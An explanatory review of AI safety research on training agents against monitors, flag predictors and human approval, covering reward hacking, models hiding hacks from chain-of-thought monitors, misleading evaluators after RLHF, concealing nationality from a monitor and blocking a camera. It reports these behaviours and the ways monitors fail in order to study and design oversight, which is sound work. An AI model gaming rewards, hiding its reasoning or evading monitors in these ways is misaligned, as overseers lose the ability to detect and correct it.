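Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a strong agent close to an imitator of a trusted person may not restrain it. The first difficulty is that training makes the imitator give high probability to what the person does, but doesn't make it rule out what the person would never do. Suppose a trusted programmer would never delete a test, but the imitator, having learned from limited examples, gives deletion a 0.1% chance. An agent that matches the imitator exactly, including the 0.1% chance of deletion, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the programmer.

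The main argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the person's actions so far, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new event happens, then pursues the agent's reward by any means. Both programs fit the past equally well because the event has never happened, so the imitator can't rule out the second. If the second is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the second program, and its total divergence will be about 20 bits, however long it continues.

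Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy can come as close as one likes to the maximum reward while its divergence in bits stays below roughly

d + K(reward) + K(event) + K(target)

K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, and d is a small constant. The target combines the reward level the agent aims for with the probability of the history so far. More examples of the person's behaviour help only by making simple new events rarer, and the complexity of the simplest new event left grows extremely slowly.

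This is worrying only if the reward is flawed enough that nearly maximal reward means bad behaviour, the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour, and something simple and new happens while it is acting.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model, playing a teacher in a conversation. A second copy played the student, and the teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Training limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the permitted divergence. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added little to the total. GPT-3.5 judged the original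 teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think that a teacher would stay silent like this in far fewer real conversations than that, so the agent probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Penalties on the surprisal of each step have a similar weakness, because a repeated silence, like the third deleted test, stops being surprising once the observer has adjusted to it.

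One objection is that no real system can be the ideal imitator in the proof, since nobody can run every possible program. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but answer that a failure in such a careful reasoner is a reason to worry about systems that come closer to it. Another objection is that the experiment doesn't show the kind of reward-seeking the proof describes. Cohen and colleagues concede that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether high-reward behaviour tends to be simple. A person reading the conversation would also notice a silent teacher at once, so the experiment is evidence that the limit can fail, but not that the agent would escape a reviewer's notice.

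If developers allowed less divergence, they would block more bad behaviour but also leave less room for the improvements that training is meant to produce. The problem does not come from the choice of measure either. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting another common measure, total variation distance, works worse. Even with a perfect model of the person, it would raise the probability only of actions that maximise the flawed reward.

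Their own remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour gives it. Suppose three explanations of a trusted programmer remain plausible:

| Action | First | Second | Third | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rerun the tests | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
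| Edit the test | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.75, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.25. An agent with a finite divergence from this imitator can never edit the test, because one plausible explanation rules out that action. As long as the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, the agent is at least as close to the person as it is to the pessimistic imitator. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task, and if the explanations disagree too much, the agent will have to ask about nearly everything.

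The guarantee also depends on whose behaviour the builders model. A trusted programmer might never edit a test to hide a bug, but a reviewer who has often seen agents do so may put the chance of such an edit at 25%. An agent that stays close to the reviewer's expectations could keep editing tests for this purpose.

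## What has happened when AI systems were trained against monitors or human approval?

An agent penalized for actions that overseers are predicted to flag could learn hidden shortcuts, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether it would. Researchers have trained AI systems against related targets, including a model that imitates a person's decisions to block actions, people's approval of answers, and monitors that look for cheating.

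An agent can beat a target like these by finding actions that a person would stop but the predictor lets through. It can also exploit people's own mistakes. A developer can find the predictor's mistakes by asking people to look at the same actions, but needs some other check to find the mistakes people make.

### A copy of a person's decisions to block

The closest precedent for a flag predictor comes from *Trial without Error* (2017), in which Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games while a person watched and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Each time the person blocked an action, the game received a safe action instead and the agent lost reward. After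 about four and a half hours, the Blocker, a neural network that had learned to imitate the person's decisions, took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents trained with the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers paired it with new agents, one of which had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area.

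Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way of dying that this Blocker didn't recognise, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker allowed one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight.

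The agent could get past the Blocker without knowing anything about it. It tried many actions, and training strengthened whichever earned the most reward, so in effect it searched for the Blocker's mistakes. A person would still have stopped these deaths. The overseers were two of the researchers, who had defined the catastrophes themselves, so they made few mistakes that the agent could exploit.

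Saunders and colleagues also tried a penalty without blocking, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything they could gain from the rest of the game. In Pong, agents that had learned to avoid the forbidden area no longer received the penalty, so they forgot to avoid it. Even an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games. It stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both its learning and the randomness in its choices.

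The labels were cheap only because the untrained agent misbehaved so often. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed about 120 catastrophes to learn from:

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = about 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. Builders of a flag predictor would have the same difficulty collecting examples of flagged actions from an agent that already behaves well.

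### Training on human approval

Reviewers of AI agents rarely know precisely what to look for. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They trained two small language models by current standards, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs.

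For the questions, 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the story and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
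|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for this task | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

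The reward for programs is especially relevant because it was a simple forecast of approval. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had found that evaluators usually judged a program by running two or three easy tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those judgements. Although the reward predicted people's judgements well, training the model on it led people to accept wrong programs more often. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less.

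Later work weakens the results on story questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that training usually gave the model only the start of each story. In about 86 to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The program that calculated the reward received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

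They then reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model, giving both programs the full story and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed around 50%, or chance. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

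Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so we don't know whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, though they found that its set-up cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Their results are a good reason not to treat the original error rates as typical of training on human feedback. The original experiment is more informative about training where the judge can't check the work. A reviewer who sees a list of commands but not their effects often can't check it either.

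*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims, became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace after a model was trained on human feedback. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top rating.

### Penalising written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues (2025) tested making such a monitor part of the reward, so that models were penalised for reasoning it flagged. The penalty can suppress the visible evidence of cheating faster than it suppresses the cheating, according to Zhou and Tao's summary of the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026).

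In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

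The 61% figure overstates how many hacks the model stopped mentioning. Suppose there were 100 hacks at first, and the number grew in proportion to those features, to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model evidently wrote much less about hacking but still mentioned most of its hacks. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while hacking probably increased.

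In a comparable run, the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. A flag predictor that reads an agent's explanations could have the same effect, because the agent can lower the forecast by writing less about a shortcut while still taking it.

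### Why accurate monitors failed

Monitors that read only the model's output can fail too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on tasks with known loopholes. In the main task, the model wrote programs and could earn the full reward by replacing the tests, much like the agent in the shop example. At the start, it could solve about 20% of the problems honestly. The researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times, with the training data in different orders. All ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking.

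The researchers then subtracted reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations and trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a judge, a much larger language model given a general description of reward hacking. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole.

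The researchers tested whether the monitors were just not accurate enough by building artificial ones, which used the true label for each answer but with some labels flipped at random. An artificial monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, although the probe had scored 76% and the judge 86% in tests before training.

The rewards make this result more striking. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. Wong and colleagues calculate that under the 90% monitor, a hack earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, assuming that 35% of honest attempts succeed. The same calculation for the other monitors, using their error rates before training, gives:

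| Monitor | Hacks caught | Other answers flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Artificial, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Artificial, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |

By these figures, the judge should have worked better than the 70% monitor. Under the judge, hacks and honest attempts earned almost the same reward, whereas under the 70% monitor a hack still earned more than twice as much as an honest attempt. The judge probably fell short because its errors depended on what an answer looked like. As training strengthened the hacks that the judge missed, its real catch rate fell, and hacking earned more than the table shows. The 70% monitor's errors were random, so there was no pattern to learn and every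 hack had the same chance of getting through.

Other monitors missed many of the same hacks. In three runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training, and three other judges not used in the training lost 30 to 34% on the same answers. A second monitor is therefore only a partly independent check on the first, at least when both are language models with similar instructions.

### Which designs helped

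More capable judges were more robust. Four judges had scored fairly similarly before training, but the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training against the most robust one and 12.7% after training against the original. Letting judges reason before scoring helped one and made another worse.

Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but made the model more likely to evade the probe. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with the model giving useless answers that avoided the penalty. The agent in the earlier λ calculation similarly avoids flags by doing nothing.

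Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on easier problems ended in hacking, compared with all runs on hard ones, and training for twice as long made little difference. A model that can often succeed honestly gets more reward for honest work before it discovers the loophole.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers, replaced some hard examples with easier ones and used a stronger judge. When they used the probe, they removed flagged answers from training instead of penalising them.

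In one task, the model answered medical questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The original probe had no effect on this flattery. The improved probe and judge each reduced it by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of medical accuracy. In tests before training, the improved probe caught 75% of the bad answers but also flagged 48% of the others, so a monitor can be useful in training even when its individual alerts are unreliable.

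In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and earned extra reward for detail, so it learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, and the improved probe by only 9. But the researchers counted a biography as a hack only if it was very detailed and less than 20% of its claims had support. Eliminating hacking by this definition didn't fully restore accuracy. Under the improved judge, an average of 32% of claims had support, compared with 49% for a model trained without the extra reward for detail.

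A monitor can also deteriorate while the model's behaviour looks fine. In one coding run with a probe that flagged answers very readily, the model never hacked. But by the end of the run, the probe detected only 48% of hacks collected from other runs, down from 89%. If the model had started hacking later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the hacks.

### When the score is zero

Zhou and Tao show why a developer can't treat a low score after training as proof of success. They trained a language model on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. The model could get its reward by writing code that passed only the visible test, and they used the hidden tests to count how often it did.

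Two of their monitors measured how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer. A shortcut needs little reasoning, so settling early is suspicious. Before training, both monitors were moderately good at distinguishing hacks from honest answers (0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers did three training runs with each monitor.

| Monitor | Median score after training, all three runs | Share of answers that hacked, by run |
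|---|---|---|
| Settling on an answer, measured at five points | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Settling on an answer, measured at one point | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

The three runs with each monitor differed only in their random starting point. A developer couldn't have used the median score to tell the run with 9% hacking from the one with 93%. The average score would have misled them, because with the single-point monitor it was lowest in the run that hacked most.

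The third monitor, a probe, failed because the researchers had tested it at the end of the model's code, but during training it took its reading after an extra exchange that the software added. Its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, so it gave almost no penalty, and all three runs ended with at least 95% hacking. Builders of a flag predictor could make the same kind of mistake, for example by testing it on complete trajectories and then using it on unfinished ones.

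The study used one model and three runs per monitor, which is too little data to rank the monitors or show how often training goes wrong. But a few runs had the same score and very different behaviour, which is enough to show that the score alone isn't reliable.

### How far this carries over to predicted surprise

None of these systems learned to avoid surprising people. Most of the monitors scored misconduct or reasoning, and the Blocker came closest to forecasting which actions overseers would flag.

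Still, a surprise-based flag predictor would share the features that caused trouble. It would be a fixed program whose errors depend on what an action looks like, and the agent would have many chances to find those errors. In each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, for example, the model produced about 100,000 answers. The predictor would also face unfamiliar actions, like the deaths in Road Runner that the early Blocker failed to recognise.

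The remedies may carry over to flag predictors less well than the failures do. A more capable misconduct monitor should catch more edited tests, but a more accurate flag predictor would only reproduce the reviewer's blind spots more closely. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence of this, because its reward predicted human judgements better than true correctness did.

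Whether an AI system can exploit human error depends on the error's cause. If a tired reviewer approves 80% of bad actions, whatever they are, the misses resemble the random errors of the artificial monitors. They weaken the penalty for every bad action equally, and a developer could compensate by increasing it. A larger penalty doesn't help if the reviewer consistently overlooks one kind of action, such as editing tests. Most of the failures in Anthropic's test with the planted command were probably lapses of attention, while the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were often of a kind that people didn't think to check. A predictor fitted to real flags would learn from both kinds of error.

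Predicted surprise might also harm honest work more than the artificial monitors did, because its false alarms would mostly be unusual solutions. None of these experiments measured that harm.

It is much harder to judge how often concealment would occur in practice. In the coding experiments, loopholes were available on every problem, and using them earned far more reward than honest attempts, which usually failed. The runs on easier problems suggest that an agent has less to gain from a shortcut when it can already do most of its tasks. But these were small models, and a more capable agent might find shortcuts they never tried.

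## How can the forecast be used without rewarding concealment?

A forecast of which actions overseers will flag can encourage concealment only if it affects what the agent learns or which agent the developer keeps. Some uses of the forecast do this much more than others.

| Use of the forecast | What it changes | Pressure on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a review queue | Which actions people read | None |
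| Timing explanations and questions | When the agent addresses the user | None, if a separate program picks the moment |
| Measuring a finished model | What the developer knows | None until the developer acts on the result |
| Choosing between versions | Which version survives | Weak, but grows with the number of versions |
| Penalising in training | The agent's own tendencies | Strong |

The table assumes that the results stay out of training. If a company uses the forecast only to order its review queue but later trains its next model on the reviewers' decisions, the forecast still shapes that model. Similarly, a web agent that asks for input when it predicts an intervention becomes riskier if someone starts rewarding it for fewer interventions.

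### Choosing a version is a weak form of training

MacDermott compares two uses of the same test in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, meaning one that doesn't pursue what the developer intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

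If the developer penalises failing the test, training will probably find that tiny change. About 10% of the models that pass will then be aligned, the same as without a test. If the developer instead tests only at the end, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass.

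The 50% comes from arithmetic, while the 10% is a judgement about how training would go. Discarding models is also expensive, since the developer would need five or six attempts on average to get one that passes. Discarding helps much less when the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned.

Choosing versions by their flag rate is still optimisation, because the developer keeps the ones that score well. Suppose that, of ten versions of the shop's coding agent, six delete failing tests, two edit them and two correct the code. Discarding the versions with high flag rates removes the six that delete tests. The share of honest versions rises from 20% to 50%, but so does the share that edits tests, and the flag rate now gives little sign that anything is wrong.

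This pressure is weaker than a training penalty because the developer can only pick from versions that already exist. Picking the best of eight applies at most three bits of selection. But the selection adds up if the developer builds each new set from the previous winner. Ten such rounds could apply 30 bits, enough to pick out a one-in-a-billion variant. MacDermott accepts that real developers search in this more directed way and can overfit to a test they use only for selection, but argues that this is a much smaller problem than training on the test.

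### A review queue with a random audit

A safer design keeps the forecast out of the agent's training and doesn't rely on it alone. The flag predictor ranks actions for the reviewer, and a separate check scores them for harm, such as by placing a test order of exactly 100 euros after any change to the shop's pricing. Auditors with more time and information than the reviewer then examine a random sample of unflagged actions. The sample has to be random because the predictor and the harm check may both miss a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

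The earlier example of a surprise filter left 9,445 actions without an alert, 40 of them harmful. If the auditors examine 300 of these at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − 40/9,445)^300 ≈ 72%

More than a quarter of such audits would therefore contain no harmful action. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditors would have to examine about 700 actions.

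An audit that finds no harmful actions still puts an upper bound on how common they are. If a share p of the actions is harmful, a sample of 300 contains none with probability (1 − p)^300. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. That would be about 94 harmful actions among the 9,445, more than twice the real number. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 with no harmful actions.

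Both figures assume that auditors recognise harm when they see it. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions, the chance of finding one drops from 72% to 47%, and the upper bound doubles to 2%. Some faults are much harder to recognise. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, only one of 12 people fixed the function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. At that rate of recognition, an audit of 300 would have only about a 10% chance of finding a harmful action.

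Auditors are also likely to miss harm because it is rare in the sample. Developers could plant 30 known harmful actions among the 300, which would raise the harmful share from 0.4% to nearly 10%. They could also use the auditors' success with the planted actions to estimate how many real ones the auditors miss. That estimate will be too low if the planted actions are easier to recognise, which is likely, because nobody can imitate a kind of harm they haven't discovered.

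When an audit finds a hidden shortcut, the developer can often remove it, for example by making the test files read-only. Penalising the agent for using the shortcut would be riskier, because the agent might learn a variant that the auditors don't recognise, which would make later audits less informative.

### Reviewing what people are likely to miss

A low forecast can also be a reason for more review. If an action could do a lot of damage and the reviewer probably won't flag it, nothing else may stop it. A program could rank actions by the damage it expects ordinary review to let through:

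priority = P(harmful) × damage × (1 − P(flag))

In this example, all the numbers are invented and damage is the time needed to repair it, in minutes.

| Action | P(flag) | P(harmful) | Damage | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test | 0.05 | 0.30 | 200 | 57 |
| Delete the test | 0.80 | 0.90 | 200 | 36 |
| Correct the comparison | 0.02 | 0.01 | 200 | 2 |
| Read three years of project history | 0.10 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

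A queue ordered by predicted flags would put the deletion first and the project history second, ahead of the edited test. The new ranking puts the edited test at the top and the history at the bottom. It also works without a very precise forecast. Lowering the edited test's flag probability from 5% to 1% changes its priority by only about 4%, whereas a training penalty can succeed or fail because of differences of that size.

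The ranking needs good estimates of harm and damage. Reviewers let most actions pass, so 1 − P(flag) is close to 1 for nearly all of them, and the other two factors largely determine the order. Those estimates can't come from the reviewer's expectations or the agent's description of its work, because either may be wrong. For code, a program could trace what depends on the changed lines and check whether they affect payments or access to accounts. It would probably have rated Lovable's reversed login check as important, however routine the change looked, but it might have underestimated the danger at PocketOS, where the access token allowed more than its owners realised.

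Sending the action back to the same reviewer in the same form would achieve little, because they are forecast to let it pass. The extra review has to add something new, such as a different person or a test of the result. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully if the program sends them every routine change to important code. If developers train the agent to keep its priority score low, it could learn to split one large change into many small ones.

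### Showing reviewers how the agent worked

The audit finds problems that reviewers miss, but reviewers might miss fewer with better information. In 2026, two groups of researchers examined whether an agent's trajectory can reveal problems that are hard to see in the finished code.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) used AI reviewers rather than people in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 sets of changes. A language model compared these with reference solutions and wrote 882 comments describing problems, which served as the answer key. In an earlier check on 100 changes, a similar procedure recovered 81% of the comments human reviewers had made.

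The researchers then varied what the AI reviewers received besides the code. They also looked separately at 51 problems that explained why a solution had failed its task.

| Information besides the code | All known problems found | Problems behind failed tasks found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% | Not reported |
| Full trajectory, to challenge a first review of the code | 27.1% | 32.5% |
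| Full trajectory, with useful evidence picked out first | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| List of questions linked to steps in the trajectory | 30.4% | 40.4% |

Reviewers with the full trajectory opened only about 10% of its text, which may be why they gained so little. Questions gave them something specific to test. In one task, the coding agent wrote that a new conversion routine would still follow programmers' custom rules. A reviewer who saw this message wrote a test to check the claim and found that the routine did not follow them.

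The gains may be smaller than they look. Reviewers who received only the code didn't see the user's request, while the others could read it in the trajectory. The same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the answer key, reviewed the code and judged whether the comments matched the key. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many comments were wrong, though reviewers with the list of questions found more problems while making only slightly more comments. Reviews with the list cost $1.13 to $2.06 each, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the code alone. Using only the messages cost $0.45 to $0.60, but an agent trained to avoid flags might write less revealing messages.

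*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 things human reviewers want to know and matches them to evidence in trajectories. A trajectory shows directly which agent and model made a change, but not which specialist should look at it. It gives partial evidence for most of the other needs, such as why the change was made or how well it was tested.

Estes and colleagues propose a short summary in which every item cites the step it came from. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as its own explanation and keep it separate from the recorded results. It would also list who wrote each test and whether the agent changed it between runs, which would expose the edited test in the shop's case. They haven't yet tried these summaries on reviewers. When they do, they plan to measure mainly how often people approve incorrect changes.

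### Explanations that correct and explanations that reassure

An explanation can make an action less surprising without making the reviewer better informed. Suppose the shop's agent has deleted the test, and the developer thinks there is a 36% chance that it did so only to get rid of the failure. The agent adds, "Removed an outdated test." If an agent taking a shortcut would write this as often as an honest one, the chance should stay at 36%, even if the note reassures the developer.

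Now suppose the agent links to a dated change in the shop's pricing rules. If an honest agent could provide such a link 60% of the time and one taking a shortcut only 3% of the time, the chance that the agent took a shortcut drops to about 3%. The developer can also check the link. This explanation corrects the mistaken expectation that the old rule still applied.

Researchers could test whether explanations correct reviewers' expectations or only reassure them by showing reviewers a mix of harmful and harmless actions, with and without explanations. Explanations that correct expectations should reduce flags on harmless actions but not on harmful ones, while explanations that only reassure would reduce both. Researchers can't distinguish these results if they count only the interruptions avoided or ask users how much they trust the agent.

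### Rewarding steps that make sense in advance

Some developers will still want human judgement in the reward, and how they combine it with the other rewards matters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to do something now because it makes cheating possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that incentive. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximise only

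immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action

The overseer judges how useful each action will be later, without waiting to see its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct but not for being thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden tests.

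In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training scored almost perfectly without triggering the monitor because it had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

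In the loan experiment, the model concealed information from a monitor, but the penalty may not have caused this. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, the model still hid the information. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. It didn't learn this with MONA, but the cheating returned as the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps.

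MONA's advantage depends on approving actions before their results are known. In the loan task, when the researchers based approval on how the decision turned out after a frozen copy of a model completed the task, the agent went back to hiding nationality in the text. A flag predictor for this kind of training should therefore learn only from flags that reviewers raised before they saw the result.

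In the shop example, editing the test earned more reward than honest work because the tests then passed. Under MONA, the edit would get no credit for tests that pass in a later step. Only the approval would count, so honest work would be ahead, but just by the three percentage points between the two flag probabilities. If the agent edits the test and reruns it in a single step, the edit earns the extra reward again.

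MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. Developers therefore need steps that are small enough to judge and can't do unacceptable damage on their own. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that the method offers no guarantees, because every step of a harmful plan might look good to people.

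It also reduces performance. An agent trained this way would find it very hard to learn something like AlphaGo's move 37, whose purpose even experts couldn't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues considered this loss worth accepting for systems far more capable than people, but in 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

The main grid experiment in the original MONA work used exact approval, which no real overseer could provide. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with two learned models, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, so it may have learned too little to cheat. The result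 therefore doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

### The case for some training on the forecast

The best argument for using the forecast in training is that every reward, including passing tests, is an imperfect substitute for what developers want. Nanda makes this argument about detectors that read a model's internal activity in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Training tends to find the easiest way to earn reward, so a detector can work even if it's possible to fool, as long as fooling it is harder to learn than behaving well.

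*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment that supports this. It was run by the research organisation FAR, and its human raters preferred lies they hadn't detected. Models trained with a lie detector that caught less than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models trained with a detector that caught more than about 80% lied less than 25% of the time.

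A flag predictor would have to reach a similar level at identifying harmful actions, not just at predicting flags. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed only 39% of the silent defects, so even a perfect forecast of their behaviour would fall well short of that level.

A predictor also becomes less accurate as the agent changes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes what usually happens when developers optimise against a fixed model of human preferences: real performance improves for a while and then often gets worse, although the model's score keeps rising.

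Regularly retraining the predictor on new judgements helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds, each time collecting new judgements of its answers and retraining the reward model. Heavy optimisation pushed the real score below zero after the first round, but by the fourth the score stayed positive. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained. The best results came from keeping all the earlier judgements and restarting each round from the original model, because models that had learned to exploit the reward were hard to repair.

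These judgements came from a larger model whose preferences Wolf and colleagues treated as the truth, so new judgements could correct any mistake in the reward model. But new flags can't correct a flag predictor if the reviewers don't notice the edited test.

Renewal could also damage other safety checks. Nanda worries that if developers keep retraining a detector of internal activity while training the model, the model may become hard for any such detector to read. If they leave the detector unchanged, they can probably train a new one afterwards to check the finished model. A regularly retrained detector would probably work better as a penalty, so developers may have to choose between a stronger penalty and a more reliable check.

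*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some measures in training and keeping others for evaluation. This works only if the two groups make different mistakes. A second flag predictor fitted to the same reviewers would be a poor check on the first, and an audit that tests what the code does would be better. *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy* also argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve.

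A penalty is therefore most justified for actions that reviewers reliably notice, such as deleting tests, when the agent can usually do the task honestly. Developers would still need the random audit and would have to keep its results out of the reward. If flags become rarer while the audit finds as much harm as before, the agent is probably learning to conceal harm, and developers should stop using the penalty.
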